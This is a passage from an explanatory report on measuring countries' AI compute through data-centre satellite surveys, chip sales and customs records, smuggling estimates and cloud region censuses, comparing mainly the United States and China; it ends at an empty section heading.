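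Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site through news, company announcements, social media or earlier databases, and then look for it in satellite images. Because a large warehouse can look similar to a data centre from above, they check for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Older images show when builders cleared the land and finished the roof.

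Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application may give the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Backup capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but it is increasingly likely to be lower at the largest AI data centres.

The amount of cooling gives an estimate of the power that the computers use:

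IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to servers and network equipment. The overhead in this formula accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

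Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power from cooling equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first used their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

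Where possible, researchers compare several kinds of evidence. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that its survey covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing the survey's running total by its coverage would therefore give a very rough world total, with the highest estimate 2.6 times the lowest.

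The survey covers several times more of the world's compute than the web searches did, but it is a poor basis for estimating each country's share. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to improve geographical balance, and permits are harder to find in many countries. The survey also focuses on data centres that opened in 2024 or later and misses many under 100 megawatts. Anyone estimating a country's total compute would need to add older clusters and small university systems from other sources.

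The two lists also define a site differently. Pilz and colleagues treat a single continuous campus as a site, and tried to leave out systems spread over several campuses. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator, usually within 10 kilometres, whether or not a network connects them. The buildings in its largest entry might not be able to work together on a single job, so a report should check before calling that entry a cluster.

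### Convert power into chips

Pilz and colleagues estimate a site's peak power by starting with the chips:

peak power = power of one chip × number of chips × 2.03 × data-centre overhead

The 2.03 covers processors, memory, storage and networking, and comes from the specifications of an Nvidia server with H100s. Data-centre overhead, usually called PUE, is the site's total power divided by its IT power. They use 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. For the 200,000 chips in Colossus:

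700 watts × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 312 megawatts

About 85% of the power figures in the dataset are estimates of this kind. The rest come from owners, who may report the maximum for the whole site or for the computers alone. The Top500 gives average power during the test, so Pilz and colleagues multiply it by 1.5 to estimate peak power, then by the overhead factor. This method would raise LineShine's figure from 42.2 megawatts to about 70.

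Estimators often know a site's power but not its number of chips, so they run the formula in reverse. Each H100 needs 700 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 1,563 watts, so a 100-megawatt site that uses only H100s could hold about 64,000 of them. The table below gives the answer for other hardware, using Epoch AI's estimates of power and compute at three real sites. It assumes the same overhead of 1.10, which leaves 90.9 megawatts for the computers.

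| Hardware | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | H100-equivalents at a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B, as at Horinger in China | 476 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia H100, by the formula | 704 | 64,000 |
| Amazon Trainium, as at New Carlisle in the United States | 789 | 72,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300, as at Colossus 2 in the United States | 1,184 | 108,000 |

Someone who assumed H100s would overestimate a site's computing capacity by almost half if it used Huawei's chips, and underestimate it by about 40% if it used Nvidia's newest. Without knowing the hardware, they could only give a range of 43,000 to 108,000.

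The other terms also introduce errors. If the overhead were 1.4, which Epoch AI uses for most sites not owned by the largest cloud companies, 100 megawatts would support about 50,000 H100s. If a source quotes 100 megawatts of IT power and the reader mistakes it for the whole site's power, the estimate will be too low by a factor equal to the overhead. The 2.03 also depends on the server. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses 1.74, based on a newer Nvidia design, which alone raises the estimated number of chips by 17%.

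Another common mistake is to treat a data centre's average electricity use as its capacity. A large AI data centre's average power draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site that used 613,000 megawatt-hours in a year averaged 70 megawatts, but it probably has equipment for about 100. An estimator who put 70 into the formula would miss nearly a third of the chips.

Epoch AI narrows down the chip type by checking which chips the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened. For example, a Microsoft data centre that opened by mid-2025 probably has B200s. This works best for owners who mostly buy one kind of chip at a time. Local news, customs records and the supplier's announcements can also help.

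### Horinger and Colossus 2

Comparing two countries' AI capacity from satellite images takes many steps, as Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that the site had about 7% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Satellites photograph each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving fan leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. These ghosts helped to show that three of the buildings were running.

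Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for the buildings now running and projects 216 megawatts for all four. The projection is noticeably below what the cooling could support, apparently because Epoch AI reduced each building's capacity to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger area. This weakens the estimate, because a new AI building may be fuller or emptier than its neighbours.

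Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use, to infer that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in use. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Their estimate of the total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, which gives the 7%. Horinger's confidence interval gives a range of 3% to 13%, before allowing for any error in the Colossus 2 figure. By late November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million, which would put Horinger closer to 5.5%.

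Horinger may not be China's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 8% of the November figure for Colossus 2. The general finding holds after all these adjustments, since the largest known Chinese sites are still roughly a tenth the size of the largest American one, or less. But it compares single sites, and a country could have a large total capacity spread over many medium-sized ones.

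The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 looks much smaller when measured by electricity. Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but a smaller share of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Comparing countries in megawatts is likely to distort the results in the same way.

### What 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity means

A much broader survey, in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026), found 13.8 gigawatts of "AI-oriented" data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, was in the United States. To estimate greenhouse gas emissions, the researchers needed to know where the facilities were and how much power they used.

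They started with 9,946 data centres of all kinds and looked for public evidence of AI hardware or AI work at each site. Only 181 met their standard for direct evidence. They then trained a model on features such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling to find similar facilities. Facilities with uncertain evidence received a weight below one, so a 100-megawatt site with a weight of 0.6 adds 60 megawatts to the total.

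That weight reflects how strongly the evidence supports calling the site AI-oriented. It doesn't measure how much of the site's electricity goes to AI, and Xie and colleagues warn against reading it that way. A confirmed site gets a weight of one even if it also runs web hosting and ordinary cloud services. The total is therefore the power of buildings that do some AI work, which can be much larger than the power of the AI chips inside them.

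Epoch AI's figures suggest that AI-oriented facilities have much more power capacity than their AI chips need. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that all the AI chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 count needed just over 10 gigawatts. AI-oriented facilities already had 13.8 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, when there were far fewer chips. Cooling could account for some of the gap, but other computing and unfilled space probably account for much of it. Converting 13.8 gigawatts directly into H100s would give about 8.8 million, which is better treated as an upper limit for 2024.

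The US share of 67% still supports the 75% from Pilz and colleagues, because the two studies used different methods and units. The US share should also be lower when measured by power than by performance if American sites have more efficient chips than Chinese ones. Xie and colleagues report that China and South Korea together used 7.5 of the 57.2 terawatt-hours that AI-oriented facilities consumed in 2024, so China's share was at most about 13%. Both studies may undercount China, since public evidence about individual sites is harder to find there.

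### When planned sites count as running

In 2025 TRG Datacenters published a ranking that put US capacity at 39.7 million H100-equivalents. That figure can't have been capacity in operation, because it is more than twice Epoch AI's later count for the whole world.

A mistake in units could explain only part of the figure. Using a chip's speed with sparsity, or dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed, doubles the result, but half of 39.7 million is still almost 20 million, more than the world total. Low coverage in other datasets doesn't explain the figure either. Pilz and colleagues recorded 850,000 H100-equivalents running in the United States in March 2025, and even if they had found only a tenth of the country's capacity, the true total would have been 8.5 million.

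Planned sites are large enough to explain TRG's figure of 39.7 million H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that many would need about 34 gigawatts of IT power. Xie and colleagues found 9.2 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in the United States in 2024, but announced expansion would bring the total to 35.3 gigawatts by 2030. TRG's figure is therefore about what the country might have by then if companies build what they have announced. This doesn't prove how TRG arrived at its number, but no other explanation considered here comes close to accounting for it.

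The same confusion can appear in a single sentence of a news report. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 sites in Epoch AI's July survey, either running or under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents and about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. If all 12 million had been running, the world total would have been about 44 million. But if the total grew 3.3-fold a year from 15 million in January, it would have reached only about 27 million by July, and 27% of that is about 7 million. The other 5 million or so probably belonged to unfinished buildings.

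Even at a site that has opened, much of the published capacity may lie in the future. Epoch AI gives current and projected figures separately:

| Site | Running (H100-equivalents) | Projected (H100-equivalents) | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, October–November 2026 estimate | 81,000 | 141,000 | Early 2028 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, October–November 2026 estimate | 123,000 | 388,000 | Third quarter of 2027 |
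| Colossus 2, August 2026 estimate | 1,112,000 | 1,824,000 | Early 2027 |

Marking the two Chinese sites as "operational" and copying the projected figures would give 529,000 H100-equivalents instead of 204,000. A national list should therefore record the status of each building or phase, with the date of the evidence. Moving fans, water vapour over the cooling towers and cars outside are better evidence than a finished roof that the chips are running.

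## Check the total against chip sales and customs records

Lists of sites are incomplete because someone has to find each site first. Counting AI chips at the point of sale is easier, since a handful of companies design most of them. Analysts can estimate how many chips these companies sold worldwide, then use customs records to divide the total among countries. This top-down method includes chips at sites nobody has identified, but it depends heavily on assumed prices and can only locate chips by country.

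### Estimate how many chips companies sold

Most chip designers don't publish the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, start from revenue:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

They then convert the chips into H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision.

AMD's data-centre business took in $3.86 billion in the last quarter of 2024, but that includes ordinary server processors. AMD had reported that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion over the whole year and more than $1 billion in the second quarter. From these figures, You and colleagues estimated that AI chips made up about 47% of the last quarter's revenue, or $1.8 billion. The main model then was the MI300X, which sold for $10,000 to $15,000. If all the revenue came from that model at an average of $12,500, AMD sold about 144,000 chips. Each has about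 1.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they equal about 190,000 H100s. Given the price range alone, AMD could have sold anywhere from 120,000 to 180,000 chips.

The estimate also depends on which models a company sold, though for AMD, at least, an error in the mix changes the number of chips far more than the total computing power. AMD's AI revenue was about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it was replacing the MI325X with a newer series. That would buy about 133,000 MI325Xs at $15,000 each, or 73,000 of the newer MI355X at $27,500. The total computing power is similar, at about 176,000 and 185,000 H100-equivalents respectively, because the MI355X is roughly twice as fast and costs nearly twice as much.

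Other designers' chips have to be counted differently. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so You and colleagues take Broadcom's revenue from AI hardware, subtract the networking portion, and divide the rest by an estimated price per TPU. For the Trainium chips that Amazon uses in its own cloud, they start from two data centres that together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and assume that this is about half of all that Amazon has deployed. The Amazon figure therefore relies on the same satellite survey that an estimator might want to check against the sales total.

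You and colleagues combined outside analysts' estimates for Huawei, which vary widely for 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 AI chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. You and colleagues chose about 800,000, partly because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail, and converted this to 530,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

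Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. Its method now also covers Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, but not smaller ones such as Hygon and MetaX. Leaving those out probably makes little difference to the world total, but it could matter for China's.

### The world total

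By this method, the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published its data on 8 January 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling published in April, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. This implies a world stock of about 22 million, with a range of 19 to 26 million because the 3% is rounded.

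The two totals are compatible. The January figure probably left out most sales from the last quarter of 2025, since companies had not yet reported them. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, 15 million would become about 20 million in three months.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from a November 2026 analysis, that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have become about 45 million by the end of September 2026, or 40 to 55 million allowing for rounding. A total of this size is believable, since Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

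Starting from 22 million also weakens the argument that much of the capacity in Liang's report on Epoch AI's July survey was unfinished. The world total for July would then be 35 to 40 million H100-equivalents, and 27% of that is about 10 million. Most of the survey's 12 million could therefore already have been running.

Growth in chip sales may be slowing. Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown, but say it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

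Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this has little effect on the world total. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, it was about 2 million at the end of 2023. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had been retired, the 22 million would fall by only about 9%. The error could be larger for a country that bought most of its chips early.

### Divide the total between countries

One way to divide the world total is by owner, as Epoch AI does in a separate dataset using company disclosures and analysts' estimates, but that doesn't show where the chips are. To estimate how many chips are on a country's territory, an estimator has to follow them across borders:

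stock at end of year = stock at start + domestic production + imports − re-exports − retirements

"Re-exports" here includes exports of chips made in the country. Imports and exports cancel out worldwide, so sales figures are enough for a world total.

The table below works through one year for an invented country.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Stock at start of year | 50,000 |
| Domestic production | +5,000 |
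| Imports | +40,000 |
| Re-exports | −12,000 |
| Retirements | −3,000 |
| **Stock at end of year** | **80,000** |

An estimator who forgot the re-exports would get 92,000 chips, which is 15% too high. If smugglers had also brought in 6,000 chips that no customs office recorded, the true stock would be 86,000. And if 8,000 of the recorded chips were still in warehouses, installed AI capacity would be 8,000 chips lower than the stock.

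Domestic production means chips made in the country, wherever the designer is based. Nvidia is American, but its chips made in Taiwan count as imports if they enter the US. Huawei's chips count as Chinese production, although Huawei has relied on imported parts, including processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Counting those dies as imports too would count the same chips twice.

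Epoch AI's explorer, released in October 2026, applies this approach to customs and domestic production data. Its main result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The US share rose to 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The US result is close to the shares from lists of individual sites, while China's is lower than the 15% that Pilz and colleagues found.

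何 also reports that China has about 18% of the chips. Since it has 10% of the compute, its average chip is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips would therefore overstate China's share of capacity.

### Turn trade values into chips

The explorer makes use of the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (packaging joins the processor to its memory). Taiwan's export records are therefore a good place to start tracing them. A standard customs record gives a value and a product code, but not the chip model, so converting it into compute requires two assumptions:

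H100-equivalents = declared value × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per H100-equivalent

Suppose the invented country imported $1 billion of servers and paid $20,000 per H100-equivalent for the AI hardware among them. If AI hardware made up 80% of the import value, the country received 40,000 H100-equivalents. If it made up only 60%, the country received 30,000.

The price is hard to choose because the cost of an H100-equivalent varies greatly between chips. The next table uses figures from Epoch AI for two groups of Nvidia hardware and from You and colleagues for Amazon's chip.

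| Hardware | Value | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s that China imported legally | Almost $18 billion | 220,000 | About $82,000 |
| Servers in the Supermicro smuggling case, about half with B200s | $2.5 billion | 141,000 | About $17,700 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About $4,000 per chip | 0.67 per chip | About $6,000 |

The H20 is expensive by this measure because buyers also pay for its fast memory. The Trainium2 figure is an estimate of Amazon's own cost for the chip alone, while the Supermicro figure covers whole servers, so those two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, $1 billion of spending could represent 12,000 H100-equivalents of H20s or 56,000 in the Supermicro servers. Using the Supermicro price for China's H20 imports would give about 1 million H100-equivalents instead of 220,000. Allocating world compute to countries in proportion to their spending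 would have the same fault and overstate the compute of those that bought chips like the H20.

A rough check against US imports shows that the method can give a sensible answer. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, a category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026. At $17,700 per H100-equivalent, that would be about 8.1 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock started at 22 million and grew 2.6-fold a year, it gained about 13.5 million in those six months, and 78% of that is 10.5 million. The two results are fairly close given how many assumptions they involve. Some of the $143.2 billion paid for ordinary servers, which would lower the first result, but cheaper chips from Google and Amazon would raise it.

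### Where customs records mislead

International trade codes predate the AI boom and don't separate AI chips from other computer equipment. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerator cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, the codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Records that also give the number of items help, because an average value of $300,000 per item suggests AI servers and $600 suggests laptops. A sudden jump in trade under one code soon after a new AI chip goes on sale is also a reasonable sign of AI hardware.

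Looking only at the customs codes for chips probably misses most of the chips that enter the United States, because most arrive inside servers, phones and other finished goods, under other codes. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, calculates that the country must import about 15% of the world's chip production to account for the products it uses. But the United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips, or 3% of world imports. The same paper notes that trade statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong appears as an export twice.

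AI chips often pass through countries that assemble them into servers for customers elsewhere. Suppose a country imports 30,000 AI chips at $25,000 each, for a total of $750 million. Its factories build them all into servers worth $35,000 per chip, then export servers containing 24,000 of the chips for $840 million. Subtracting exports from imports gives minus $90 million, although 6,000 chips stayed in the country. The estimator has to convert imports and exports into chip counts before subtracting, using a higher price per chip for the servers. Even then, a modest error in either price could reduce the estimate of 6,000 chips to zero or double it, so the method is weakest for countries that re-export most of what they import.

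Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, which may not yet be running. This delay matters because the stock is growing so fast. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year and all chips are delayed by four months, as Cottier and Bye assumed for Huawei's, the number delivered is about 1.4 times the number running. A world total of 45 million delivered would then mean about 33 million in use.

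Political decisions can make the delay much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland. China's government had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An estimator could count the stored chips, each equivalent to one H100, as sold to China, located in Hong Kong, or not installed anywhere.

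### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some of the chip trade with China is illegal and doesn't appear correctly in the records. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The shipper had declared them as electric components, so a search of the usual customs codes for servers would have missed them.

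Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal some of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. At the Supermicro price of $17,700 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

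A mismatch doesn't prove illegal trade. Importing countries usually record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries may record only the next stop, so legal shipments through Singapore could produce a similar gap. Import values also normally include freight and insurance, though these add only a few per cent. Even so, it is hard to explain a sixfold difference between the two sides' totals by legal trade, especially for products subject to export controls.

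Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggling in two ways. The first starts from chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legal buyers. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of this:

- US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million of these reached China, but other passages suggest that at least half of them did.
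- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its data centres. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

The researchers then adjusted for allegations that might be wrong and for smuggling that nobody detected. A simplified version of the calculation includes three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest, for a total of about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate and that investigators have detected about 25% of all diversion. Multiplying 190,000 by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000, close to the full model's 530,000. The detection rate has by far the largest effect. At 10% the simplified answer would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000. Epoch AI based its 25% partly on detection rates for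 tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may differ considerably from the rate for chip smuggling.

The second approach estimates black-market sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give about 120,000 chips, or nearly 150,000 after adding the 18% of chips that Epoch AI assumes went directly to users. Over both years, the full version of this model gives 700,000 H100-equivalents.

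Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers gave more weight to the diversion model, yet the combined median is closer to the resale model's. They explain that averaging two estimates with a long upper tail raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrowing is questionable because it assumes the two models' errors are unrelated. Both models rely on press investigations that may describe some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty could be wider than the published interval.

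Other estimates are similar, partly because they share their data. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their figure to get 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's resale model also draws on Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI's total compute is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its number of chips is only 23% higher. Most of the difference in compute comes from the chip models, since Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

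C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that documents explicitly mentioned. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That equals about 960,000 H100s if it is the power of whole data centres full of H100s, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if it is the power of the computers alone and they are as efficient as those in Colossus 2. Both results are well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026 and could include another year of smuggling.

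### How much AI compute China has

Epoch AI's smuggling report also makes it possible to estimate China's whole stock. According to the report, public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025, so the legal and domestic part was about 1.2 million. Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 accounts for about 710,000 of this and the H20 for 220,000, which leaves around 270,000 for older Nvidia chips and other suppliers. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.9 million, roughly a third of it smuggled. With the low and high smuggling estimates, the total would be 1.5 million or 2.8 million.

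The table below compares this with other estimates. The official figures are for 16-bit speed and Epoch AI's are for 8-bit, but this makes little difference because the main chips in China have about the same speed relative to an H100 at both precisions.

| Estimate | Date | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues' recorded total, multiplied by 5 to 10 | March 2025 | 1.0–1.9 |
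| CAICT's official total | June 2025 | 0.8 |
| National Data Administration's official total | December 2025 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's legal, domestic and smuggled chips | December 2025 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| 10% of an estimated world stock of 22 million | December 2025 | 2.2 |
| MIIT's official total | June 2026 | 2.2 |

The three estimates for December 2025 are closer than their different methods would suggest, though two of them rely on Epoch AI's data. The official total should be lower than Epoch AI's because it is meant to cover working facilities, while Epoch AI counts delivered chips. If chips start running four months after delivery, 1.9 million delivered would mean about 1.4 million running, with a range of 1.1 to 2.1 million. The official total of 1.6 million is well within that range.

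The comparison also helps determine whether the official figures use chip speeds with sparsity, which is not stated. If they did, the December total would be only 0.8 million, below the range. This suggests that the official figures exclude sparsity, unless they also leave out many private clusters.

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty in China's total, with a gap of 1.3 million H100-equivalents between the low and high estimates. Huawei's output is the second largest. If Huawei's entire 2025 production were the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips, all of them the newer 910C, China's estimated total would fall by almost 400,000 H100-equivalents. The total also depends on whether it includes the chips waiting in Hong Kong, or those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude.

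Peak speed may overstate how much computing power China's domestic chips provide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year before its publication, but adds that this is based on rated speed and may not reflect real-world performance. A national estimate for China is more useful if it lists Huawei's chips, legally imported Nvidia chips and smuggled ones separately, since each has a different margin of error.

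## Assign cloud capacity to a country

Cloud companies own much of the world's AI hardware and rent it to customers in other countries, so an estimator has to decide which country each chip belongs to. For example, an American company might own chips in Ireland and rent them to a French company. Customs records can show that the chips entered Ireland, but not who owns or rents them. Cloud companies keep chip numbers secret, but they publish which types customers can rent in each place.

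### List the regions and the chips they offer

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, set out a way to compare countries using these lists. The OECD published it as a working paper. It covers the public cloud, which is computing that anyone can rent on demand, and has four steps:

1. Choose the leading providers. The method uses nine, which together receive according to the OECD over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. They are Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.
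2. List each provider's cloud regions and the country where each one is.
3. Record which types of AI chip customers can rent in each region, using the providers' websites and ordering pages.
4. Classify each country by whether its best chips suit training or only inference.

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes the researchers' first attempt at this, in October 2023, with the six American and Chinese providers. They looked for five Nvidia chips: the V100, A100 and H100, and two versions made for China, the A800 and H800. They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training and the V100, from 2017, as more useful for inference. No provider offered the A800 or H800 anywhere.

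A single region can determine a country's category. Three of Australia's nine cloud regions offered V100s. One of those three also offered A100s, which was enough to put the whole country in the training category.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The 2023 census found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies (it counted Hong Kong and Taiwan separately from mainland China). Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the five chips. The researchers named three groups of countries after the familiar division between the Global North and the Global South:

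| Group | Best chips available | Economies in October 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, India |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, Finland, United Arab Emirates |

Of the OECD's 38 members, 13 were in the Compute North, 4 were in the Compute South and the other 21 had no public cloud AI chips.

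The researchers chose these groups because they were interested in regulation. A Compute North government could require developers to pass an audit before they train a model in a local data centre. A Compute South government could control which finished models run on local chips, but would have less influence over how developers make them. A Compute Desert government could do neither through the public cloud.

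The labels mislead readers who take them to describe all the AI compute in a country. Finland was in the Compute Desert, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips. At 16-bit precision, those chips equal about 4,600 H100s, probably more than many regions in the Compute North had for rent. The Compute Desert also groups rich countries that can build their own machines with all of the world's poorest countries.

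A later census covered what all nine providers offered at the end of 2024. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 with chips suitable for training and nine with chips suitable only for inference. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, cites the same research in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* but says that 32 countries host the compute needed for advanced AI development. The better figure for advanced AI development is 24, since the 32 includes countries with only inference chips.

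The two censuses don't form a reliable time series. In 2023 Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s, but the later census found that Brazil was the only South American country with public cloud AI compute. The number of cloud regions in China with AI chips fell from 27 to 22, even though the number of providers rose. Cloud companies may have withdrawn older chips, or the researchers may have stopped counting them.

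### Why training chips are concentrated

US export controls explain why no Chinese region offered the H100 in 2023, but not why most other countries had only older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from large cloud companies, and suggest two explanations. New chips may reach the United States first and spread later. Or new chips may stay concentrated there, because the first large group of AI developers was American and cloud companies gain from putting their training chips in a few very large sites. Developers elsewhere can usually send a training job to the United States without losing much speed.

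Distance matters more for inference than for training, because a voice assistant becomes annoying to use if each request has to cross an ocean. That would explain why V100s were more evenly spread than A100s. Some training still has to stay local for legal or political reasons. Japan, the United Kingdom and France, which all have active AI developers, each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s.

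Later evidence supports both explanations to some extent. Between the two censuses, the number of regions with AI chips rose from 11 to 27 in the European Union and from 22 to 26 in the United States. The three added European providers can account for at most six of the EU's 16 extra regions, so the chips spread to more places. But Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the US share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

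### Regions are a poor measure of quantity

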